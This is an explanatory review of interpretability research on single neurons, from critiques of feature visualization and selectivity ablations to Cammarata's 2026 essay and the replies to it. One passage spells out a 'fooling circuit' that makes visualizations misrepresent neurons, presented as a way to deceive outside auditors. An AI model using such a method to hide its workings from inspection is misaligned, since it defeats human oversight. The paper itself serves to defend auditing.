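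Leavitt and Morcos think pictures of single neurons can lead to similar mistakes, and they borrow an example from the researcher Huszár. In it, a neuron responds to random static, where each of an image's 10,000 pixels varies independently around gray with a standard deviation of 1. The single most probable image is plain gray, but the small deviations add up, so almost every sample of static lies about √10,000 = 100 units from gray. Feature visualization may therefore return a gray square for a neuron that actually fires for static.

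### Removing neurons that favor one class

Much of the critics' evidence concerns class selectivity, the degree to which a neuron prefers one of the categories that a network sorts images into. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, computed it from the neuron's average activation for each class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

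Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average across all other classes. Suppose a neuron averages 6 on cars, 3 on ships, 2 on cats and 1 on dogs. The other three classes average 2, so its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron with the same average for every class scores 0, and one that fires for a single class scores 1.

To test whether networks rely most on their selective neurons, the team, then at DeepMind, removed neurons one at a time by fixing their activation at zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less damage than removing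 others. Selective neurons were also no more important than others in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which InceptionV1 was also trained.

Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also captures neurons that are informative about several classes. They also found that removing neurons harmed performance more in networks forced to memorize shuffled labels than in networks that could learn real patterns. Heavy dependence on a few neurons may therefore be a sign of poor learning. They warned that studying highly selective neurons, or images optimized to excite single neurons, "may be misleading".

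But overall accuracy can hide a large effect on a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a neuron that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

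In the layer Zhou and colleagues studied most closely, more than half the neurons, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will be large partly by chance, but chance doesn't explain why the damage fits what the neurons appear to detect. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also hurt fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a neuron's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the largest drop in any one class well. Leavitt and Morcos describe the DeepMind result in their critique but omit this finding, which makes single neurons look less important than the evidence suggests.

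### The sentiment neuron

The best-known striking neuron in a language model at the time came from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. That unit alone classified IMDB movie reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together. The researchers inferred that the unit contained almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

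*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested this by training simple classifiers on the network's units, with and without the sentiment neuron. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent on four collections of reviews.

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment neuron removed | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.8 | 91.9 | 88.5 |
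| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.5 | 87.0 | 84.5 |
| Customer reviews | 91.4 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| IMDB | 92.3 | 91.8 | 91.5 |

Removing the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. The two researchers then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most sets beat the sentiment neuron alone on the Stanford reviews. This refutes the claim that one unit holds nearly all the information. It also shows how easily people can misread an impressive score when nobody has tried the obvious comparison.

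Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal, so they measured whether other units also carry information about sentiment. They did not remove the neuron from the language model and look at how its writing changed. Their result therefore does not show that the network ignores the neuron, because a neuron can influence what a model writes even if a hundred others carry much the same information. When Radford and colleagues had earlier held the neuron at a positive value in the language model itself, the model wrote positive reviews. A negative value produced negative reviews, though some of these still contained positive sentences.

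### Training a network to do without selectivity

Removing a neuron has a further limitation, which the critics themselves point out. Training adjusted all the other neurons on the assumption that this one would be there, and several neurons may do the same job, so that losing any one of them does little harm. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore intervened during training. They changed the quantity that training minimizes to

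loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

With α = −1, a network with a classification error of 2.00 and an average selectivity of 0.35 has a loss of 2.35. If training reduces selectivity to 0.22 without changing the error, the loss falls to 2.22. A negative α therefore discourages class-selective neurons, and a positive α encourages them.

The researchers trained 20 networks at each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Networks with selectivity as low as 0.12 still did as well as ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity twentyfold lowered accuracy by only about two points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

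Selectivity might only have moved from single neurons into directions, where the penalty did not apply. However, a search for the combinations of neurons with the highest class selectivity found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, although the last two layers before the output changed little. The experiment is good evidence that image classifiers can work well with few class-selective neurons. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which do have such neurons and may well rely on them, even if other networks can be trained to work without them.

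### From a weak hypothesis to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos end their critique with a worked example of the kind of claim they would like to see. They start with a poor hypothesis and improve it in steps:

1. Very weak: feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning.
2. Weak: if feature selectivity is important, networks should contain feature-selective neurons. A search could come up empty, but a few such neurons might exist by chance, and finding them would not show that the network needs them.
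3. Average: if feature selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing feature-selective neurons should lower accuracy. This is a causal claim, with an experiment that can test it.
4. Strong: removing neurons selective for a particular feature, such as curves, should lower accuracy on images that contain it, such as round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on features spread across neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

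The last version is better because it predicts where the damage will occur and tests two explanations against each other. Zhou and colleagues had come close to it two years earlier, when they found that removing a bed neuron makes a network worse at recognizing bedrooms. The Clarity team had done much the same with its detector for right-facing heads.

The test is hard to interpret, however. InceptionV1's curve detectors overlap in orientation, so removing one might not reduce accuracy much, because others still respond to the same curves. The comparison also favors directions, because a researcher who can choose any combination of neurons can always find one that represents curves about as well as the best single neuron, and often better. Removing that direction is therefore likely to do somewhat more damage than removing the neuron, even if the network relies mostly on single neurons.

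### What people can predict from the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen ran the human experiments that the critics said were missing, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed participants images that strongly excite one of InceptionV1's neurons and others that excite it least. Participants then had to say which of two new photographs excites the neuron more, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

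Feature visualizations made by Olah's method helped participants, but ordinary photographs from the dataset helped more. In the first experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations. With photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% with feature visualizations and 91% with photographs.

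This study also has the best evidence on cherry-picking. It compared neurons that Olah and colleagues had presented as especially interpretable, plus a few the researchers chose themselves, with randomly drawn neurons. People did slightly better on the chosen neurons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experts also did not do significantly better than laypeople. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the published pictures evidently did not come from a few interpretable neurons among thousands of uninterpretable ones.

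People can solve this task just by matching appearances. A participant who took the curve detector 3b:379 for a clock detector, for example, would still choose many of the right pictures. Olah and others value feature visualization because it should distinguish a curve detector from a clock detector. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this advantage directly. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that excites the neuron more, which requires some idea of what part of the photograph matters.

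The study had 323 participants, recruited online. Those who saw feature visualizations were right about 67% of the time, and those who saw photographs or a mixture of both did equally well. Those who saw no examples were right 60% of the time. A simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants. A patch of fixed size is a crude way to isolate a cause, which probably lowered everyone's scores, but the test was still a fair comparison between feature visualizations and photographs.

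Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel returned to the matching task in the largest study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 randomly chosen neurons in nine image networks. With photographs as examples, people scored around 80% for every network. Bigger networks and more training data did not help, and two of the newest designs did worse than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine.

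Using slightly less extreme photographs had a much larger effect on scores. Until then, the two photographs in each question had been the ones with the most extreme activations in the dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers instead chose photographs with activations around the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations they fell almost to chance. People had learned what excites a neuron most, but this told them much less about how it behaves just below its peak. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. They consider such tests impractical for whole models, though a close reading of every neuron would cost far more.

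More recent work suggests that the method of making the images was part of the problem. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a study of large vision models, describes a repeat of the patch test with 174 participants, three networks and several visualization methods, including a newer one called MACO. Both the visualization method and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly, so the weak results of 2021 may not hold for every method or network.

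### Pictures that can be made to mislead

The Tübingen tests concern what people learn from feature visualizations of ordinary networks. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the images can be wrong about the network itself. They built a small "fooling circuit" that makes a feather neuron look like a donut neuron. It contains a detector E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. F is the original feather neuron, D is a donut neuron, and k is a large number such as 100:

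- B = ReLU(D − k × E)
- C = ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))
- A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so the large penalty reduces B to zero and A equals F. The new neuron A then responds to feathers, as the old one did. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C drops to zero, A equals D, and the optimization moves toward an image of a donut. The team applied this method to every neuron in InceptionV1's last layer and could make the visualizations show whatever it wanted, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, the team made all 512 neurons in a layer of another network produce nearly the same image, with no loss of accuracy.

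The practical danger is that a company could add such a circuit to a model before an outside auditor inspects it, and nobody suspects that InceptionV1 contains one. But the same team also tested the unmodified network. They made a visualization for each class, passed it through the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those for real photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a class's visualization resembled those for photographs of that class about as little as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the visualizations to explain how the network processes a cat. It matters less for curve detectors, since the team examined only visualizations of output neurons, and curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels.

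The last part of the paper argues mathematically that knowing where a function is highest reveals little about the function elsewhere. For example, two functions can both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 without ever falling, but one stays near 0 until just before the end while the other jumps almost to 1 at the start. Their highest and lowest points are identical, but at x = 0.5 one is close to 0 and the other close to 1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for neural networks in general. Without further knowledge of the function, no way of reading the images can guarantee better predictions than guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, and real neurons may be much better behaved. The team recommends using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining it with other evidence, as Olah had recommended.

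### How far the replies succeed

The critics' experiments measure preference for a class, while the Clarity team's main claims concern features such as curves. A neuron that responds perfectly to curves might average 3 on clocks and 2.5 across all other classes, since most photographs contain curves. Its class selectivity would be 0.5/5.5, or about 0.09, so penalizing class selectivity during training would do little to eliminate it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they had not measured selectivity for features. The negative correlation they found on CIFAR-10 between a neuron's class selectivity and its importance also came almost entirely from early layers, as one would expect if those layers consist of edge and curve detectors that many classes share.

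Several of the seven arguments from Olah's group, such as the drawn curves and the handwritten circuit, are causal, so the charge that the group relied only on pictures is also too strong. These experiments establish what causes the neuron to fire and how, but they don't test the fourth hypothesis, which is about how much InceptionV1's classifications would suffer without its curve detectors.

A third reply is that researchers in a young field need room to explore before they know which hypotheses are worth testing. Olah and Jermyn later made this case at length, and the high-low frequency detectors, which nobody had predicted, are a good example of what exploration can find. Leavitt and Morcos largely agree, calling intuition an "indispensable first step", but they object when researchers stop there. The Clarity team went further with its curve detectors, moving from observation to hypothesis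 to experiment, but five years later *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still found that nobody had applied this sequence systematically to vision models. It proposes finding features with sparse autoencoders, then suppressing them to see whether the model's output changes as predicted.

The criticism that researchers cherry-pick neurons is weaker than it was in 2020, at least regarding how readable the images are. The complaint about missing human studies was fair, and when others ran them, the field's signature images did no better than plain photographs. The most damaging criticism for everyday practice is that researchers judge neurons by their strongest responses. Cammarata's hand labels guard against this for one curve detector, but most entries in the team's catalog had no such check. The sharp drop in scores at the 99th percentile suggests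 that a label based on a neuron's top images may describe only a small part of what the neuron does.

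## One neuron read twice: cats, cars and the V shape

Neuron 4e:55 is unit 55 in mixed4e, one of InceptionV1's later layers. It fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues used it to show that studying a neuron closely doesn't always reveal a single clear meaning. Six years later, on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of that essay who now works at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He argues that he and his co-authors misread 4e:55 and that it detects a V shape. He also argues that most neurons in current language models have one main meaning, and that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. Cammarata drew both conclusions about 4e:55 from the same pictures, so the question is what evidence could show which is right.

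### What cats and cars have in common

In 2020, Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron responds to something cats and cars share. They based this on feature visualization, which produced images containing a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". The whiskers are fair evidence that the neuron responds to more than an outline, but they don't rule out that it also responds to one. An image optimized for a neuron that responds mainly to a V and slightly to whiskers would contain both, and most people would notice the cat before the V.

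The neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity. In 2023, the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used it to show general readers why nobody could simply look up what each neuron means.

Cammarata describes changing his mind in a passage quoted in *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the essay and the reactions to it. He opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and, for once, spent a few seconds wondering what single thing the neuron might detect. It seemed obvious to him that the answer was a V shape, because a cat's pointed face has a V-shaped outline and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

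News reports of the essay list more examples. IBTimes UK says the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* says it does not fire for a Doberman's face or a snail's shell.

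Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. A fox looks like a cat, so a cat detector might fire for one. A neuron for cats and cars would also not fire for Dobermans and snails. The flames and the pool table are much better evidence, since they resemble cats and cars only in outline. How much better depends on how strongly the neuron fires for them. If it fires nearly as strongly for a pool table as for a cat, the V shape explains most of its behavior. If the response is a tenth as strong, the V may be only one part of a cat detector and a car detector that happen to share a neuron. Cat legs, the third item on the 2020 list, fit the new label less obviously than the other two.

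Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the neuron still detects cats and cars in the new version, and the V shape is the feature underlying both. This is a weaker claim than calling 4e:55 a V-shape neuron, and probably more accurate, given the whiskers. If the neuron responds to whiskers, headlights and Vs, it has several triggers after all, and the remaining question is whether there is a reason the network combined them.

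Other neurons in the network provide some evidence that the V shape is not a coincidence. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata counts more than a hundred "generalized pose neurons" in InceptionV1, each of which detects a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. One V-shaped coincidence among thousands of neurons would not be surprising, but a hundred neurons that together cover many poses would be hard to explain as coincidence, much as ten curve detectors in ten orientations were.

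He also recommends an exercise drawn from this experience. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it to someone without using groups of nouns, for example as "pointed" rather than "cats and cars". This can reveal something that a list of objects hides, but it also makes it easier to fool oneself, because abstract words apply to more things. A large share of photographs contain something pointed, and an inventive reader can find an adjective that fits almost any two objects.

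### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

The V shape is a property that all the neuron's triggers have in common. Cammarata's main explanation for apparently mixed neurons does not require one. He calls it recursive generalization, and his clearest example comes from a language model:

1. Early on, the neuron detects the letters "iy".
2. It grows to detect "diy", which contains those letters.
3. It then grows to detect "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy" at all.

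Someone who saw only the first and last triggers would call the neuron polysemantic. The middle trigger is linked to one by spelling and to the other by meaning. Cammarata compares this to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. He first came across the idea while working on *Multimodal Neurons* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), in what he now calls a forgotten subsection, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training. He has since done so, and reports that the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

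Under superposition, any two unrelated things could share a neuron as long as they seldom occur together. A reader could then learn almost nothing from which things are grouped, whereas under recursive generalization the grouping is informative.

Chains like this are easy to invent afterwards. With enough intermediate steps, anyone can get from cats to cars ("cat", "Jaguar", "car"), even if the network learned nothing of the kind. But the hypothesis is testable because it concerns how the neuron developed. If the neuron started to respond to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", the story would be wrong. Researchers can check this by saving copies of a network during training and measuring the neuron's response to each trigger in each copy. Finding the links in the predicted order, in neurons chosen in advance, would be much stronger evidence than a chain that a researcher reconstructs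 from the finished network.

One of Cammarata's examples passes a different kind of check. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on Bengali text and on web addresses encoded in Base64, a scheme that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had found an arbitrary mixture. Then, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led to "pr". Nobody would have guessed this from the strings, so he didn't stretch a label to cover them. Many English words contain "pr", so as a control it would help to know how often it also appears in decoded addresses that don't excite the neuron.

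### The car that nobody read back

Cammarata also withdraws the evidence that introduced superposition, the car detector that seemed to spread into dog neurons. He writes that he and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and thought it stored the car in the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now finds that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. He never saw a second circuit of this kind, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

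This correction is serious because storing the car among the dog detectors only made sense if the network recovered it later. Without that step, the circuit may show only that car parts help to detect other things. The correction doesn't rule out superposition. The experiments on tiny networks still stand, but they show what a network can do when its designers give it too little room, and they don't establish whether large networks do the same.

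His strongest evidence on that question comes from retraining InceptionV1. The Clarity team could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer. Cammarata blames design flaws that made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made them look worse. When he retrained the network with architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He writes that with less room, the network's neurons covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one car neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger versions it split into detectors for specific cars.

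If networks mixed concepts because they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed them most. They didn't, which counts against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. The figure of 99 to 100% is less reliable than the comparison between the old and new designs, because "easily interpretable" is a judgment, and a researcher who has learned to look for shared shapes will judge more neurons interpretable than he would have in 2020. But if the same researcher finds the old design's last layer messy and the new design's clean, generous judging alone can't explain the difference. Cammarata says that the original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, although even there the least legible neurons he could find had spread to neighboring concepts.

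Others had begun to return to neurons before the essay appeared. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of a sparse autoencoder, so an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't need more parts than one in terms of learned features. This result leaves open what each neuron means.

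### How OpenAI scored explanations in 2023

The numbers that made headlines compare the new essay with a project that Cammarata himself had started at OpenAI. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to explain all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. For each neuron they took three steps:

1. GPT-4 received short texts that excite the neuron strongly, with the activation marked on every token (a word or piece of a word), and wrote a brief explanation such as "references to boats".
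2. A separate run of GPT-4 received only the explanation and some new texts, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token.
3. The researchers computed the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the explanation was no help.

Suppose the explanation is "references to boats", and GPT-4 predicts activations of 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0 for six tokens, the third of which is "boat". If the real activations are 0, 0, 9, 0, 3 and 0, the score is about 0.94. If the neuron has a second trigger that the explanation missed, and the real activations are 0, 0, 9, 0, 9 and 0, the score falls to about 0.63, even though the explanation is right about boats.

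About 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, the researchers' rough threshold for a good explanation. This score was based on a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron. On random texts alone, about 0.2% of neurons passed. Cammarata therefore describes the 1.7% as coming from "our most generous measure".

A neuron may score low because it has no simple meaning, because GPT-4 explained a simple neuron poorly, or because GPT-4 failed to apply a good explanation. The project therefore counted the neurons that one procedure could explain, but many people, including Cammarata, took that count as evidence about the neurons themselves.

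### The audits of 2026

Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. If the judgments are right, a sample that large puts the share for the whole network very probably between 66% and 74%, so the main uncertainty is whether the neurons were judged correctly.

The second audit counts poles in Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model from Alibaba. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Neurons in GPT-2 XL output almost nothing below zero, so each effectively has one pole. A neuron in Qwen3 multiplies two numbers, a gate and a second value that can be negative. If the gate is 2 and the second value is 3, the activation is 6; if the second value is −3, the activation is −6. Later neurons receive opposite signals in the two cases, and the inputs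 that produce those signals may be unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

Counting poles is reasonable for reading a circuit, because only one pole of a neuron is active at a time. But with 90% of poles clean, both poles would be clean in about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) if the two were independent. Even in those neurons, the two poles could have unrelated functions.

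| Count | What it covers | Who or what judged | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | GPT-4, by predicting activations | Correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL | Cammarata with newer AI tools | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Poles in Qwen3-32B | Cammarata and colleagues, partly with an automated tool | One main job | About 90% |

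Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The biggest difference is in the standard used. In 2023 an explanation had to predict a neuron's behavior token by token, so a neuron with one main meaning could easily fail. The boat neuron above might respond to boats, and half as strongly to harbors, sailors and the word "board". An explanation that mentions only boats would capture its main meaning but predict many tokens badly. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL, which come from the same network, don't show how much of the rise is due to better tools and how much to an easier question. Rescoring the new descriptions of those 500 neurons by the 2023 method would separate the two effects.

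In a long note, Cammarata discusses how much the 90% figure depends on choices, such as whether to count weak activations, which bring in more meanings. For example, a Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a Titanic neuron to other voyages and to steam engines. The automated tool also made mistakes. It listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but on inspection these were cases where the word "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata writes that when he and his colleagues examine such "unrelated jobs" in depth, they almost always find something of this kind. In the small sets he has studied more closely, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

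The Titanic correction is convincing because anyone can check whether "boat" comes next. But corrections like this can only raise the score unless someone checks the tool's favorable judgments just as carefully. If the tool can miss a connection between two triggers, it may also miss a second trigger.

### The illusion for BERT

Judging neurons by their strongest responses has misled researchers before. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The sentences came from several bodies of text, including Wikipedia, books and Quora questions. A neuron's top sentences often shared a clear pattern within one body of text but a different pattern in another. Directions chosen at random produced the same effect, so a clear pattern in the top sentences was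 not even evidence that BERT used the direction for anything in particular.

The researchers traced this partly to the texts, each of which covers only a small range of possible English sentences, and partly to how BERT arranges sentences internally. A neuron that encodes something complicated will look simple if the sampled sentences that activate it are all of one kind.

Suppose a neuron's top sentences in a collection of news reports are all about elections, and its top sentences in a collection of recipes are all about portioning dough. Someone who saw only the news would call it an election neuron. Someone who saw both and wanted a single concept might propose "dividing a whole into shares". That could be a real discovery, as the V shape may be, or just a phrase broad enough to cover two unrelated responses. The examples that suggested the phrase fit it either way, so testing it requires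 new ones, such as sentences about splitting an inheritance or a restaurant bill.

The same problem may have affected the 2020 reading of 4e:55. The Clarity team looked at photographs from ImageNet, in which pointed things are often cats or cars. They might have noticed the V shape at once if they had looked at logos or road signs.

After Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay in November, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raised a general form of this objection. Interpretability is largely meant to anticipate what a model will do in situations nobody has seen, so an explanation should predict more about those situations than a reader could guess from the prompt. The post proposes testing explanations on unusual kinds of text, including gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and puzzles whose pattern the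 model has to learn from the prompt itself.

### How other researchers responded

Some of the first reactions were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that people may remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were mostly less enthusiastic. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes joked that half his feed was outsiders hailing a second coming and the other half was interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, calling the essay "fine".

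Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that researchers may be able to understand part of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that the picture is complete. For example, a neuron for pointed objects, combined with a neuron for socks, could play a part in a plan to take over the world.

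*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, gives two more objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

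Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers can know what most neurons mainly do and still know very little about how billions of connections combine them into an answer. Cammarata expects that knowledge to improve as the work proceeds, because each neuron researchers understand narrows down what its neighbors can be doing, as in a crossword. But he calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

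Cammarata partly concedes that the definition is loose. In the note on thresholds, he writes that he doesn't consider a single score very important and kept one only because early readers felt lost without a rough number. He cares more about why things share a neuron. This is a fair reply about the exact percentage, but it doesn't fully answer Nanda, because the claim that mixtures are not arbitrary depends on the word "related", which is as loose as "one". A simple control would be to mix the top examples of two randomly chosen neurons and ask the same judges whether this invented neuron has one job, two related jobs or an arbitrary set. If the judges often found a connection, the low share of arbitrary mixtures among real neurons would be weak evidence for the claim.

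### What the companion paper measured

Goodfire published its fuller evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the rest unused.

They first tested how much the weak activations matter by zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts at each step. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons have most of their influence when they fire in the top 3% of their range or, on the negative side, the bottom 3%. This partly answers the complaint that Cammarata looked only at strong activations.

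It answers Nanda's worry about completeness less well. An average can hide a large effect on rare cases, as it did with Zhou and colleagues' bed neuron. Text that reveals a dangerous plan is presumably rarer than images of bedrooms, so an average could hide an effect on it even more easily.

The team then asked what role a neuron plays instead of what its triggers have in common. For a given firing, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result, and they grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. This is better than asking a reader whether two things seem related, because the groups come from the network's own connections. It is also a different claim from saying that every neuron means one thing, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

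*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), who were working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the fourth Gospel's author. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. So a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a simple effect on the output. Whether to call the John neuron polysemantic is mostly a matter of definition, but predicting when it will fire still requires knowing that it responds to both password cracking and the Gospels.

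Tigges and colleagues' last set of results comes closest to what the critics asked for. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- The team replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones that a model had simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the harm from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that any such replacement could undo.
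- From the descriptions, a model wrote new texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is hard to get with a bad description. It serves much the same purpose as feature visualization did for curves, with the advantage that the texts are readable, but it too covers only the neuron's peak activations. The first test is the easiest to pass. If a neuron fires for Colorado, the overly broad description "places in the American West" would still separate its passages from random ones almost perfectly, because random text seldom mentions Colorado or anywhere else in the American West.

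inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked how far the first finding, on weak activations, extends to other models. The post covers 23 open models and asks how many neurons each must keep, on every token, for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, their own rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. None of this bears on whether a neuron has one meaning, but it does bear on the hope of reading a whole model. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an account of one word would involve hundreds of thousands of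 them.

### A test that a stretched description would fail

Pictures that contain a cat or car but no V, or a V but no cat or car, can settle which description of 4e:55 is right. Examples of the first kind are a round-faced Persian cat and a flat-fronted van, and examples of the second are a pool table and a plain drawn V.

| Picture | If the neuron detects a V | If it detects cat faces and car fronts | If both matter |
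|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | Fires strongly | Fires strongly | Fires strongly |
| Round-faced cat, flat-fronted van | Silent | Fires strongly | Fires weakly |
| Pool table corner, drawn V | Fires strongly | Silent | Fires weakly |

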